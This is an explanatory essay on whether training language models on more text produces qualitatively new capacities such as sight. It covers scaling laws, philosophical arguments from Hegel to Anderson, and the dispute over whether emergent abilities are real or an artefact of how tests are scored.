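# Does training on more text give language models qualitatively new capacities, such as sight?

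## What is scaled, and what would count as a new capacity?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Developers train a model mostly by having it predict text from a very large collection of writing. Since about 2020 they have made these models much larger, and the larger ones can do things the smaller ones could not, such as add three-digit numbers. After some further training with pictures, they can also answer questions about a photograph. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Some think a larger model is just a better predictor of text. Others think that enough growth produces new kinds of capacity, so that a model trained only on text might even acquire sight.

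Much of the disagreement depends on what developers increase when they "scale" a model and what people mean by a "new" capacity.

### Predicting the next token

In next-token prediction, a model being trained on the sentence "A ripe banana is yellow" receives the first four words and outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, perhaps 40% for "yellow", 15% for "soft", and almost zero for "Tuesday". The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of "yellow" in that position. The same happens at every other position in the sentence and across billions of other sentences.

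A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens in their training collection, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate about six operations per parameter per token, with two used to produce the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND operations. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10^23. Scaling means raising model size, training data and computation together.

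The usual measure of progress is the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the true next token. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the true next token is "yellow" and the model gave it a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.92. At 80% it would be 0.22, and at 1% it would be 4.6. Averaging over many tokens gives one number for the whole model. This stage is called pretraining because developers usually train the model further afterwards, for instance to follow instructions.

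### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. When neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula that most later work starts from:

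L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b by fitting the curve to finished training runs.

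As an invented example, suppose that E = 1.80, A = 400, B = 1,000, both exponents are one third, and every model trains on a trillion tokens. The data term is then always 0.10. A model with one billion parameters has a size term of 0.40 and a total loss of 2.30. The loss is 2.22 at two billion parameters, 2.13 at five billion, and 2.09 at ten billion. Making the model ten times larger therefore takes ten times the computation to train and lowers the loss by about 9%, with no sudden drop along the way. The typical (geometric average) probability of the true token rises from about 10% to about 12%. Another tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss only to 1.99.

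These figures are close to real ones. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published plot and found that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues had reported did not fit it, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. They estimated E at 1.82 and the two exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37.

The form of the equation has held up better than the first set of constants, though not perfectly. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested it on two large grids of training runs. Within the range of model sizes and data used for fitting, its average error was less than 1%. For runs larger than any in the fit, the average error was 2.5% on one grid and 5.2% on the other. They attribute part of the error to adding the last two terms, which treats model size and data as independent when each makes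 the other more useful. Raising the sum of those two terms to a fitted power cut the 5.2% error to 0.7% but barely changed the 2.5% error. The law describes measured curves, and nobody has derived it in a way that guarantees it will continue to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not settle whether a model will gain new capacities, because the loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a test in which models of the GPT-3 family, in a range of sizes, were asked who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave no significant probability to the right names. Larger ones put most of their probability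 on George Washington for both questions, and only the largest answered both correctly. Yet the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly with size across these same models.

### Modality, encoder, representation

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or sound. A text-only model has trained only on text, including computer code. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one modality.

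A text-only model can't take a photograph as input, because it accepts only a sequence of text tokens. To handle images, developers add a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). A small connecting network, the projector, then converts those vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words.

The language model also encodes everything internally as vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input. In everyday use, the word also means the vector itself, such as the activations with which a model encodes the word "banana". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that this engineering term refers to an internal encoding, and that showing the encoding represents something in the world, in the richer philosophical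 sense, requires a separate argument.

### Three senses of "new"

Researchers usually call a new capacity "emergent", but Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey the competing definitions in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and find no consensus. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, count at least four uses of the word, two of which are opposites: some writers call an ability emergent because the model had no explicit training for it, and others because the model learned it from the training data. Three senses matter for whether more training text gives models qualitatively new capacities, and a capacity can be new in one sense but not in another.

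A capacity may be new in the sense that small models lack it and large ones have it. The most widely used definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), builds on this and adds that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. Three-digit addition is the standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with six billion parameters got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers disagree about whether jumps like this are real or come from the way the answers are scored.

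The ability to add appeared late, but it is much less new when judged against the training task, because next-token prediction rewards it. Web pages and textbooks contain sums, and when a text reads "317 + 254 =", the next tokens are "571". There are too many sums of this length for all of them to appear in the training data, so a model must add to predict the answers reliably.

The terms "small" and "large" also need care. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, solved 100% of a set of simple additions without any training specific to arithmetic. Other models in the GPT-3 family failed on a different test set, so the results are not exactly comparable, but they are consistent with a warning from Wei and colleagues that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed and may fall with better training data. Parameter count is also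 only one measure of size. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but it was trained with about the same amount of computation on more than four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

A capacity can be new in a second sense if it goes beyond what the training task seems to require. Suppose a user gives a model a few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then one without a label. The model completes the text with the right label, although its parameters have not changed and nobody trained it to sort reviews. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) uses this example to explain how a task can take the form of next-word prediction. Learning from a few examples in the prompt became widely known with GPT-3, but it may not be unique to large models. Rogers and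 Luccioni cite work in which much smaller models also managed tasks from a handful of examples. They concede that those models had a lot of help, such as reformatted inputs, but reply that the published results for large models often depended on carefully chosen prompts.

The words "seems to require" are important in that definition. Rogers and Luccioni object that nobody can show an ability to be independent of the training data without searching the data for everything that might have taught it, and that no adequate method for such a search exists. Looking for exact copies of the test questions is not enough, because a similar passage may have taught the ability just as well. The objection is sound against anyone who claims that an ability owes nothing to the training data, but it does not refute the weaker claim that matters here, that training on a single, general task produced a skill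 nobody had set as a target.

Finally, a capacity may be new in modality, meaning that it works on a kind of data the language model never trained on. Such a capacity also goes beyond the training task, which is only to predict text. It need not be new with size. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained text-only models at five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, attached the same vision encoder to each, and tested the results on questions about images. Scores generally rose with model size and with the amount of text in pretraining, but not evenly. Reading text and charts inside images depended mostly on model size, while on tests of spatial understanding and counting the largest models gained the most from additional text. Han and colleagues describe a general improvement, with no threshold at which sight appeared. They used one random seed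 throughout, so small differences between neighbouring sizes may be noise.

### Present already, or easily acquired

People who report that a language model "can see" may be describing what the text-only model does without modification, or what it does after engineers have added parts and trained it further.

A text-only model can already draw by writing code. Han and colleagues cite several studies in which language models wrote programs that rendered objects and whole scenes in two or three dimensions. The model must have learned something about shapes and spatial relations from its training text, but its input and output are both text, and it processes no image at any point. This knowledge about the visual world differs from sight in the sense of taking in a picture.

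A language model can acquire the ability to answer questions about photographs. Han and colleagues typically trained the language model on 30 billion tokens of text before introducing any images. They then trained only the projector on one million captioned images, keeping the encoder and the language model fixed. Finally, they trained the system on 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers, about two million of which included images. The encoder had already learned from images before these experiments. A system that can describe a photograph after this training is no longer a text-only model, and its ability comes partly from the added components and the image data.

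How easily a model acquires an ability can still be evidence of what it had learned before. If a few million examples are enough where one might have expected billions, the model had plausibly already learned something useful from text. Researchers use the term "visual prior" for whatever a model has learned from text that helps it with visual tasks. The natural way to measure it is to compare the model with a system that has the same encoder and the same image training, but whose language model was never trained on text.

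It is not always clear whether a model already had a capacity or acquired it. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment that connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear projection, about the simplest connection possible. The combined system captioned images and answered questions about them well. Because the connection added so little, much of what the task needed must already have been in the two models. But the vision model had been trained on images, so this result alone doesn't show that the ability came from training on text.

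## Where does the argument that quantity becomes quality come from, and what does it prove?

People who expect larger models to gain new capacities often rely on the general idea that enough growth in quantity becomes a difference in quality. Its best-known wording, "quantity has a quality all its own", is usually attributed to Stalin or Lenin. In *quantity/quality*, a query to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mullins (2021) found no use of the phrase before 9 June 1978, when *Science* quoted Ruth Davis using it. It spread quickly from 1980, and many early users credited Lenin. In a reply, Goranson (2021) thought Lenin was an unlikely source because so much of Lenin's writing is available in translation.

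### Hegel's nodal points and Engels's law

The idea is much older than the wording. Hegel argued in *Science of Logic* (1812–1816) that a thing can grow or shrink within a certain range and remain the same kind of thing, but that past some point its quality changes too. He called a scale with several such points a nodal line. Water is the standard example. Between 0 and 100 °C, heating only makes it hotter, but at 100 °C it turns to steam. Hegel describes the change as a leap, and he objects to explaining it by the gradual change in quantity, which here is the gradual rise in temperature.

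Hegel meant to derive all this from the concepts of quantity and quality. In *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, McTaggart (1910) judged the whole treatment invalid, arguing that Hegel was not entitled to use the concept he started from. That criticism does not affect the examples, because they are observations.

In *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels turned the idea into a law of nature and took much of his evidence from chemistry. In the paraffins, a series of compounds made of carbon and hydrogen, adding more of the same two elements gives a different substance every time. Each member has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the one before, so methane is CH4, ethane is C2H6 and propane is C3H8. These first three are gases, while the highest member Engels knew of, with 16 carbon atoms, is a solid.

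Engels's law is weaker than it sounds. He writes that qualitative changes can only occur through the addition or subtraction of matter or motion. If so, quality never changes without some change in quantity, but adding quantity may still leave quality unchanged. To argue from the size of a language model to its abilities, someone would need the further claim that adding quantity will change quality.

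Engels also did not think that the law could prove a particular case. The philosopher Eugen Dühring had accused Marx of deducing from Hegel that a sum of money becomes capital once it is large enough. Engels answered in *Anti-Dühring* (1877) that Marx had first worked out from wages and working hours that an employer needs a certain minimum sum, and only then remarked that the result agreed with Hegel.

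Some changes of quality can still be predicted. Engels points out that chemists could predict the boiling points of paraffins they had not yet encountered, and that Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to describe gallium before it was discovered. These predictions relied on a known pattern in the properties of many substances, not only in their quantities.

### Turing's pile and Anderson's molecules

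Turing (1950) applied the idea to machines when answering an objection he credits to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to. On that view, an idea put into a machine produces a response and then dies away, like a neutron that enters an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) below the critical size. In a large enough pile, one neutron sets off a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing suggests that most human minds are subcritical, since an idea presented to them prompts less than one new idea on average, while a few minds turn it into a whole theory. He then asks whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

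In an atomic pile, a smooth change can have an abrupt result. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the expected total from a single neutron is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. That gives 2 neutrons at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Enlarging the pile raises k steadily because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through the surface. Turing offers no way to measure k for minds and no evidence that it rises with size. He admits that the passage is not a convincing argument and calls it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

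The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its best-known scientific form in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but rejects the "constructionist hypothesis" that someone who knows those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe. He argues that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

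He begins with the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. The nitrogen slips through the base and back, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting up or down. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips a tenth as often. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is much heavier, nobody had observed flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image. The same physical laws govern all these molecules, but a chemist has to treat the handedness of sugar as a fixed property, which would make no sense for ammonia.

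This series has no threshold. The flipping slows until it no longer matters, so a difference in kind need not arrive suddenly. Anderson does describe sharp phase transitions in large systems, but they are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. They are also hard to foresee. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone did. Anderson also warns that the way complexity appears in simple physical systems may have no useful parallel with the way it appears in biology and culture.

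### How the argument entered machine learning

Many people became convinced that the idea applied to language models because of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2, from 2019, had about ten times the parameters and training data of the original GPT. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* cites GPT-2's long, coherent texts as an example of a qualitatively new capability. GPT-3, a year later, had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Given a few examples in the prompt, it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do arithmetic.

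In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, Gwern Branwen (2020) argues for the strong scaling hypothesis. On this view, once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Branwen contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, in which size matters but researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

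The reasoning behind the strong version is that a model which keeps getting better at predicting text eventually runs out of easy things to learn. It learns letter frequencies, then words, then which words occur together, and the remaining errors are rarer and harder to fix. For example, a reader notices at once when a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream calls her "he", but Branwen estimates that always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, would improve a model's predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character.

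Branwen had not found this convincing as a forecast. A perfect predictor of text might have to understand it, but training one might take more text than exists, or networks too large to build. GPT-3 weakened these doubts. Branwen had suspected the returns were already diminishing and that further growth would be hard to justify once models reached 100 billion parameters, but the scaling curve continued as before.

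Steinhardt (2022) made the link to Anderson explicit in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a post in the series *More Is Different for AI*. In the series, he argues inductively that researchers should expect machine-learning systems to keep changing in kind as they grow, because they have done so already, as systems in physics, biology and economics do.

### The argument, premise by premise

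Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. In many systems, a large enough increase in quantity produces a new kind of behaviour.
2. Language models are such systems, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 did things that smaller models could not.
3. Developers can keep scaling models, and the pretraining loss will keep falling.
4. The falls in loss that developers can afford are large enough to bring further new kinds of behaviour.

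Therefore, larger models will gain further qualitatively new capacities.

Water, crystals and atomic piles show that growth can change how a system behaves. But people picked these examples because they show such a change. A pile of lead never goes critical, however large, because lead does not sustain a chain reaction. Whether size matters depends on how the added units interact, and physicists found that out by studying the units or by running the experiment.

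The evidence that language models resemble uranium more than lead comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Something clearly changed between them, but it is less clear how much. In *Larger Language Models May Disappoint You*, the blogger nost (2021) points to a comparison in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that was trained further on each task. So a much smaller model could do some of what looked new in GPT-3. A larger model may also score higher because it is better at guessing which task the examples illustrate, without being better at the task. Still, BERT-Large needed separate training for every task and GPT-3 did not, and this flexibility was what had impressed Branwen.

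The claim that the loss will keep falling is the best supported, although it rests on fitted curves. nost accepts it for the near future but adds that the loss might stop falling later, if the patterns that remain are too hard for the models to learn.

Most of the disagreement concerns whether affordable reductions in loss produce new abilities. nost grants that a model which had truly learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of human abilities, but points out that this does not determine how quickly the abilities arrive. The argument matters now if a tenfold increase in scale makes a model noticeably smarter, but it has no practical importance if that takes a hundred successive tenfold increases. The abilities people care about might even depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

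Branwen answers that GPT-3 was visibly more capable than GPT-2. The essay estimates that the loss fell by about half between the two models, but the calculation mixes units. The figure for GPT-2, 3.3, uses base-2 logarithms, while the figure for GPT-3, 1.73, comes from a scaling formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The correction helps the argument a little, because it means that a smaller improvement in prediction accompanied the same change in behaviour.

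Given this record, it is reasonable to bet that another increase of similar size will bring something new. But the record covers only two models, and we can't predict from it what the new thing will be or at what size it will appear. Branwen asks whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and whether anyone knows what larger models will learn, and answers both questions "Not that I know of."

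If Anderson is right about construction, a researcher who knows how next-token prediction works cannot derive from it whether a larger model will develop a sense of space, so confident forecasts either way are suspect. Engels's chemists could forecast new substances because they had found a pattern in the properties of known ones. Forecasting a model's abilities would likewise require a pattern in its abilities, but the scaling law describes a pattern in the loss. Sight presents a further difficulty because it concerns images, while the training data being increased is text. The general argument gives no reason to think that text contains what a visual task requires.

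### What plays the part of temperature?

Researchers sometimes call a jump in a model's abilities a phase transition. Physicists describe a phase transition using a control parameter, which the experimenter changes, and an order parameter, a measured property of the material that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. For iron, the control parameter can be temperature and the order parameter is magnetisation, which is zero above about 770 °C and appears spontaneously below it.

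For a language model, the control parameter could be the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the amount of computation or the pretraining loss. Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, object that "scale", unlike temperature, is not a single quantity, because it refers to an enormous body of interdependent text, the changing parameters of a network, or both. This objection can be partly answered, since an experimenter can vary one number while keeping the design and the mix of data fixed, and temperature also summarises the motion of countless particles. But adding text also changes its content, because new books bring new facts, whereas heating water adds no new kind of molecule.

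An order parameter is harder to find. The usual candidate is a test score, which depends partly on how the tester marks the answers, whereas magnetisation reflects how the atoms in the iron are arranged. The counterpart in a language model would be a measurement of the network's internal structure that changes when the ability appears.

Krakauer and colleagues find a case of this kind in unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type of network used mainly for images. In double descent, a network's loss on test data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Guth and Ménard found that the peak in loss coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights. Krakauer and colleagues would not accept double descent alone as evidence of emergence, because ordinary linear regression can also show it.

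### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the rules that govern the parts, but someone with enough computing power could derive it from those rules. It is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. A language model's output probabilities follow from its parameters and input by ordinary arithmetic, and running the model carries out that derivation. Claims about what larger models can do therefore concern weak emergence at most. Anderson's claim about matter does too, since he accepts that the fundamental laws hold everywhere.

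Wei and colleagues introduced an even less demanding definition for language models. Whether an ability counts as unpredicted depends partly on the forecasting method, so it could stop counting if someone finds a better method.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that scientists mean something else by emergence. On their account, a property is emergent when the parts of a system have organised themselves so that a new, shorter description can predict what the system does. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure and mass, without tracking individual molecules. Such organisation can develop gradually, and performance can jump without it. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the final control loop and then work perfectly, but that improvement is not emergent.

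Training makes it harder to show that a language model's abilities are emergent. When water freezes, simple and nearly identical molecules form an order that nobody put into them. Training, by contrast, adjusts each of a model's parameters individually, using a vast record of what people know. The more that record contains about the world, the less surprising it is that the model picks some of it up. Krakauer and colleagues see little reason to call an ability emergent if training has in effect programmed it into the network.

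Defenders of the weaker usage can reply that a developer who finds an unforeseen ability in a larger model has the same practical problem whatever the ability is called. They can also argue that training doesn't rule out emergence, since Krakauer and colleagues count bird flocks and the receptive fields of visual neurons as emergent even though evolution or learning shaped the parts. Krakauer and colleagues accept this point, but they ask for evidence about internal mechanisms in addition to scores. They mention one possible example, a study in which a model's test loss fell sharply as it acquired new internal syntactic structure.

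The reply is enough to defend the claim that large models have abilities which smaller ones lacked and nobody predicted, but it does not justify citing freezing water or Anderson as a reason to expect more such abilities. The physical examples support that expectation only if something like a physical reorganisation happens inside the network, which a test score cannot establish. Krakauer and colleagues concede that they have no theory of which tasks a model can master just by getting larger and which require a qualitative change in its internal structure.

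## Do new abilities appear suddenly, or does the measurement make it seem so?

The current dispute over sudden abilities began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues gathered published test results for five families of language models: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, LaMDA, and PaLM. They found dozens of tasks on which the smaller models in a family scored no better than chance while a larger one scored much better.

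### The reported thresholds

Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question. The tasks included doing calculations, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and taking multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark). In another task, the prompt laid out a small grid in text, and the model had to learn what spatial terms, such as compass directions, meant in it. For each ability, Wei and colleagues noted the smallest model that showed it and the number of arithmetic operations used to train that model.

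| Ability | Training operations | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Directions in a text grid | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion |

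These thresholds are rough because each model family has only a few sizes. The next smaller PaLM model has 62 billion parameters and took about a tenth of the computation, so the ability to do Word in Context could have appeared anywhere between the two. GPT-3's developers had suspected that it failed this test because of its network design or next-token prediction itself. But Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM succeeded just by being larger, without the redesign GPT-3's developers had proposed.

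The thresholds also depend on how developers design and train a model. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from differences in design. Once researchers know about an ability, they can also find ways to produce it in smaller models. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to work only for models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

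### How a score can create a jump

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the sudden jumps. Exact match, a common score, gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so it can hide gradual progress on long answers. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

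*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) generalized the suspicion that the measurement makes new abilities seem sudden. The paper argues from the scaling law that as a model grows, its loss falls smoothly, so the probability it gives to each correct token rises smoothly. The test converts that smooth rise into a jump in the score.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the tester uses exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. For three models with p = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, this is about 0.001, 0.35 and 0.90. The first model seems unable to do the task, and the last seems to have mastered it. But if the tester counts wrong tokens, these models make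 5, 1 and 0.1 errors per answer on average. By that count, most of the improvement comes between the first two models, whereas exact match shows a larger gain between the last two.

A short test can hide the early progress. With 100 questions, the model at p = 0.5 has a 91% chance of getting none right, the same score as a model with no ability at all. With 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula gives only the general shape of the curve.

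Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. The model earns a point if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. If it gives the correct option 30% and a wrong one 32%, it gets nothing, but moving three percentage points from the wrong option to the correct one earns the full point. When the correct option overtakes the wrong ones on many questions at about the same size in a model family, the score jumps although the probabilities have hardly changed. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

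### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability to produce longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. The improvement looked gradual when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to get the right answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

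The experiment covers only four model sizes, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, so an abrupt change between those two would be hard to distinguish from a gradual one. The experiment gives better evidence that the small models' scores were never truly zero.

For most other families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published scores. BIG-bench has 39 preferred scoring methods, but more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent there appeared under just two, exact match and multiple choice. This share is informative because BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and most of its methods showed no jumps at all. Some jumps may also be due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about ten model families, there are roughly 88,000 possible curves (the paper puts the number at about a million), and a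 few are likely to look abrupt.

The researchers could also rescore LaMDA because its outputs were available. When they replaced the usual score on several multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

They then created similar jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen limit, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly at a certain network size. They got a similar result with networks that classified handwritten characters when they gave a point only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

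So a scoring rule can produce a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth. This may not explain every reported jump, and the paper says that language models may have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### What the objection leaves standing

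For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The answer is 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit doesn't help measure whether the model can add. All-or-nothing scoring also suits long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin the result. If p is the chance of getting each step right, someone who needs ten correct steps in a row cares about p^10, so for that person the jump is real. But this argument is about usefulness, and it is compatible with the view that nothing sudden happened in the model.

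Other jumps remain when a different scoring method is used. Wei reports that when models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the loss on the correct answer has a sharp bend that would be hard to predict. Several BIG-bench scores that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same model size as the all-or-nothing score. Wei also found that the rise in arithmetic performance between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters is still visible when model size is plotted on an ordinary scale, although some critics had attributed such jumps to the logarithmic scale that the graphs usually use.

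Some tasks may be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result shows that one ability can require a minimum model size, but not that the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list do. Wei and colleagues had suggested something similar for multi-step reasoning, though only as an intuition.

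Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability that small language models gave to one correct token. This score is continuous, yet it stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous behaviour under continuous measurements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps.

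A jump in ability during training can cause a jump between model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models made the jump earlier on average, so when training ends, a larger model may have the ability while a smaller one has yet to acquire it.

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities partly by their unpredictability. They knew that the loss on correct answers was improving in small models, but they could not use it to predict when exact-match scores would rise. A smooth curve found afterwards may explain a jump without having made it predictable. When Wei wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could forecast exact-match or multiple-choice scores from smoother metrics.

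### Thresholds in the loss

Model size is an awkward measure of progress, since Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted test scores against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to three trillion tokens each, and tested saved versions about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models used the same mix of English and Chinese text, the same way of dividing it into tokens and the same general design, so their losses were comparable.

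Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size. When they plotted the scores against training computation instead, the curves for different sizes separated on most tasks. On eight of the test sets, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems (GSM8K) in English and in Chinese.

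If an ability appears once the loss falls to a fixed level, that would explain why the model size at which it appears varies. In the invented scaling law used earlier, a model with N parameters trained on a trillion tokens has a loss of 1.90 + 400/N^(1/3), which reaches 2.2 at about 2.4 billion parameters. With an eighth as much text, the part of the loss due to limited data doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and a model needs eight billion parameters to reach 2.2. If the ability appears at that loss, a researcher comparing only model sizes would report two different thresholds.

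Du and colleagues also checked whether the scoring method had produced the threshold. For MMLU and C-Eval, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually, and found the same threshold.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without using the question. For a question with four options, this score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so zero is perfect. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always answers "A" with complete confidence averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though both ignore the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has begun to connect questions with answers, and Du and colleagues saw such scores only once the loss had passed the threshold.

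They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and calculate that only the largest model did better than random guessing on the four tasks where the jumps seemed to disappear under the Brier score. This weakens one of the main tests of the mirage claim, although the calculation depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues adjusted the scores for the number of options.

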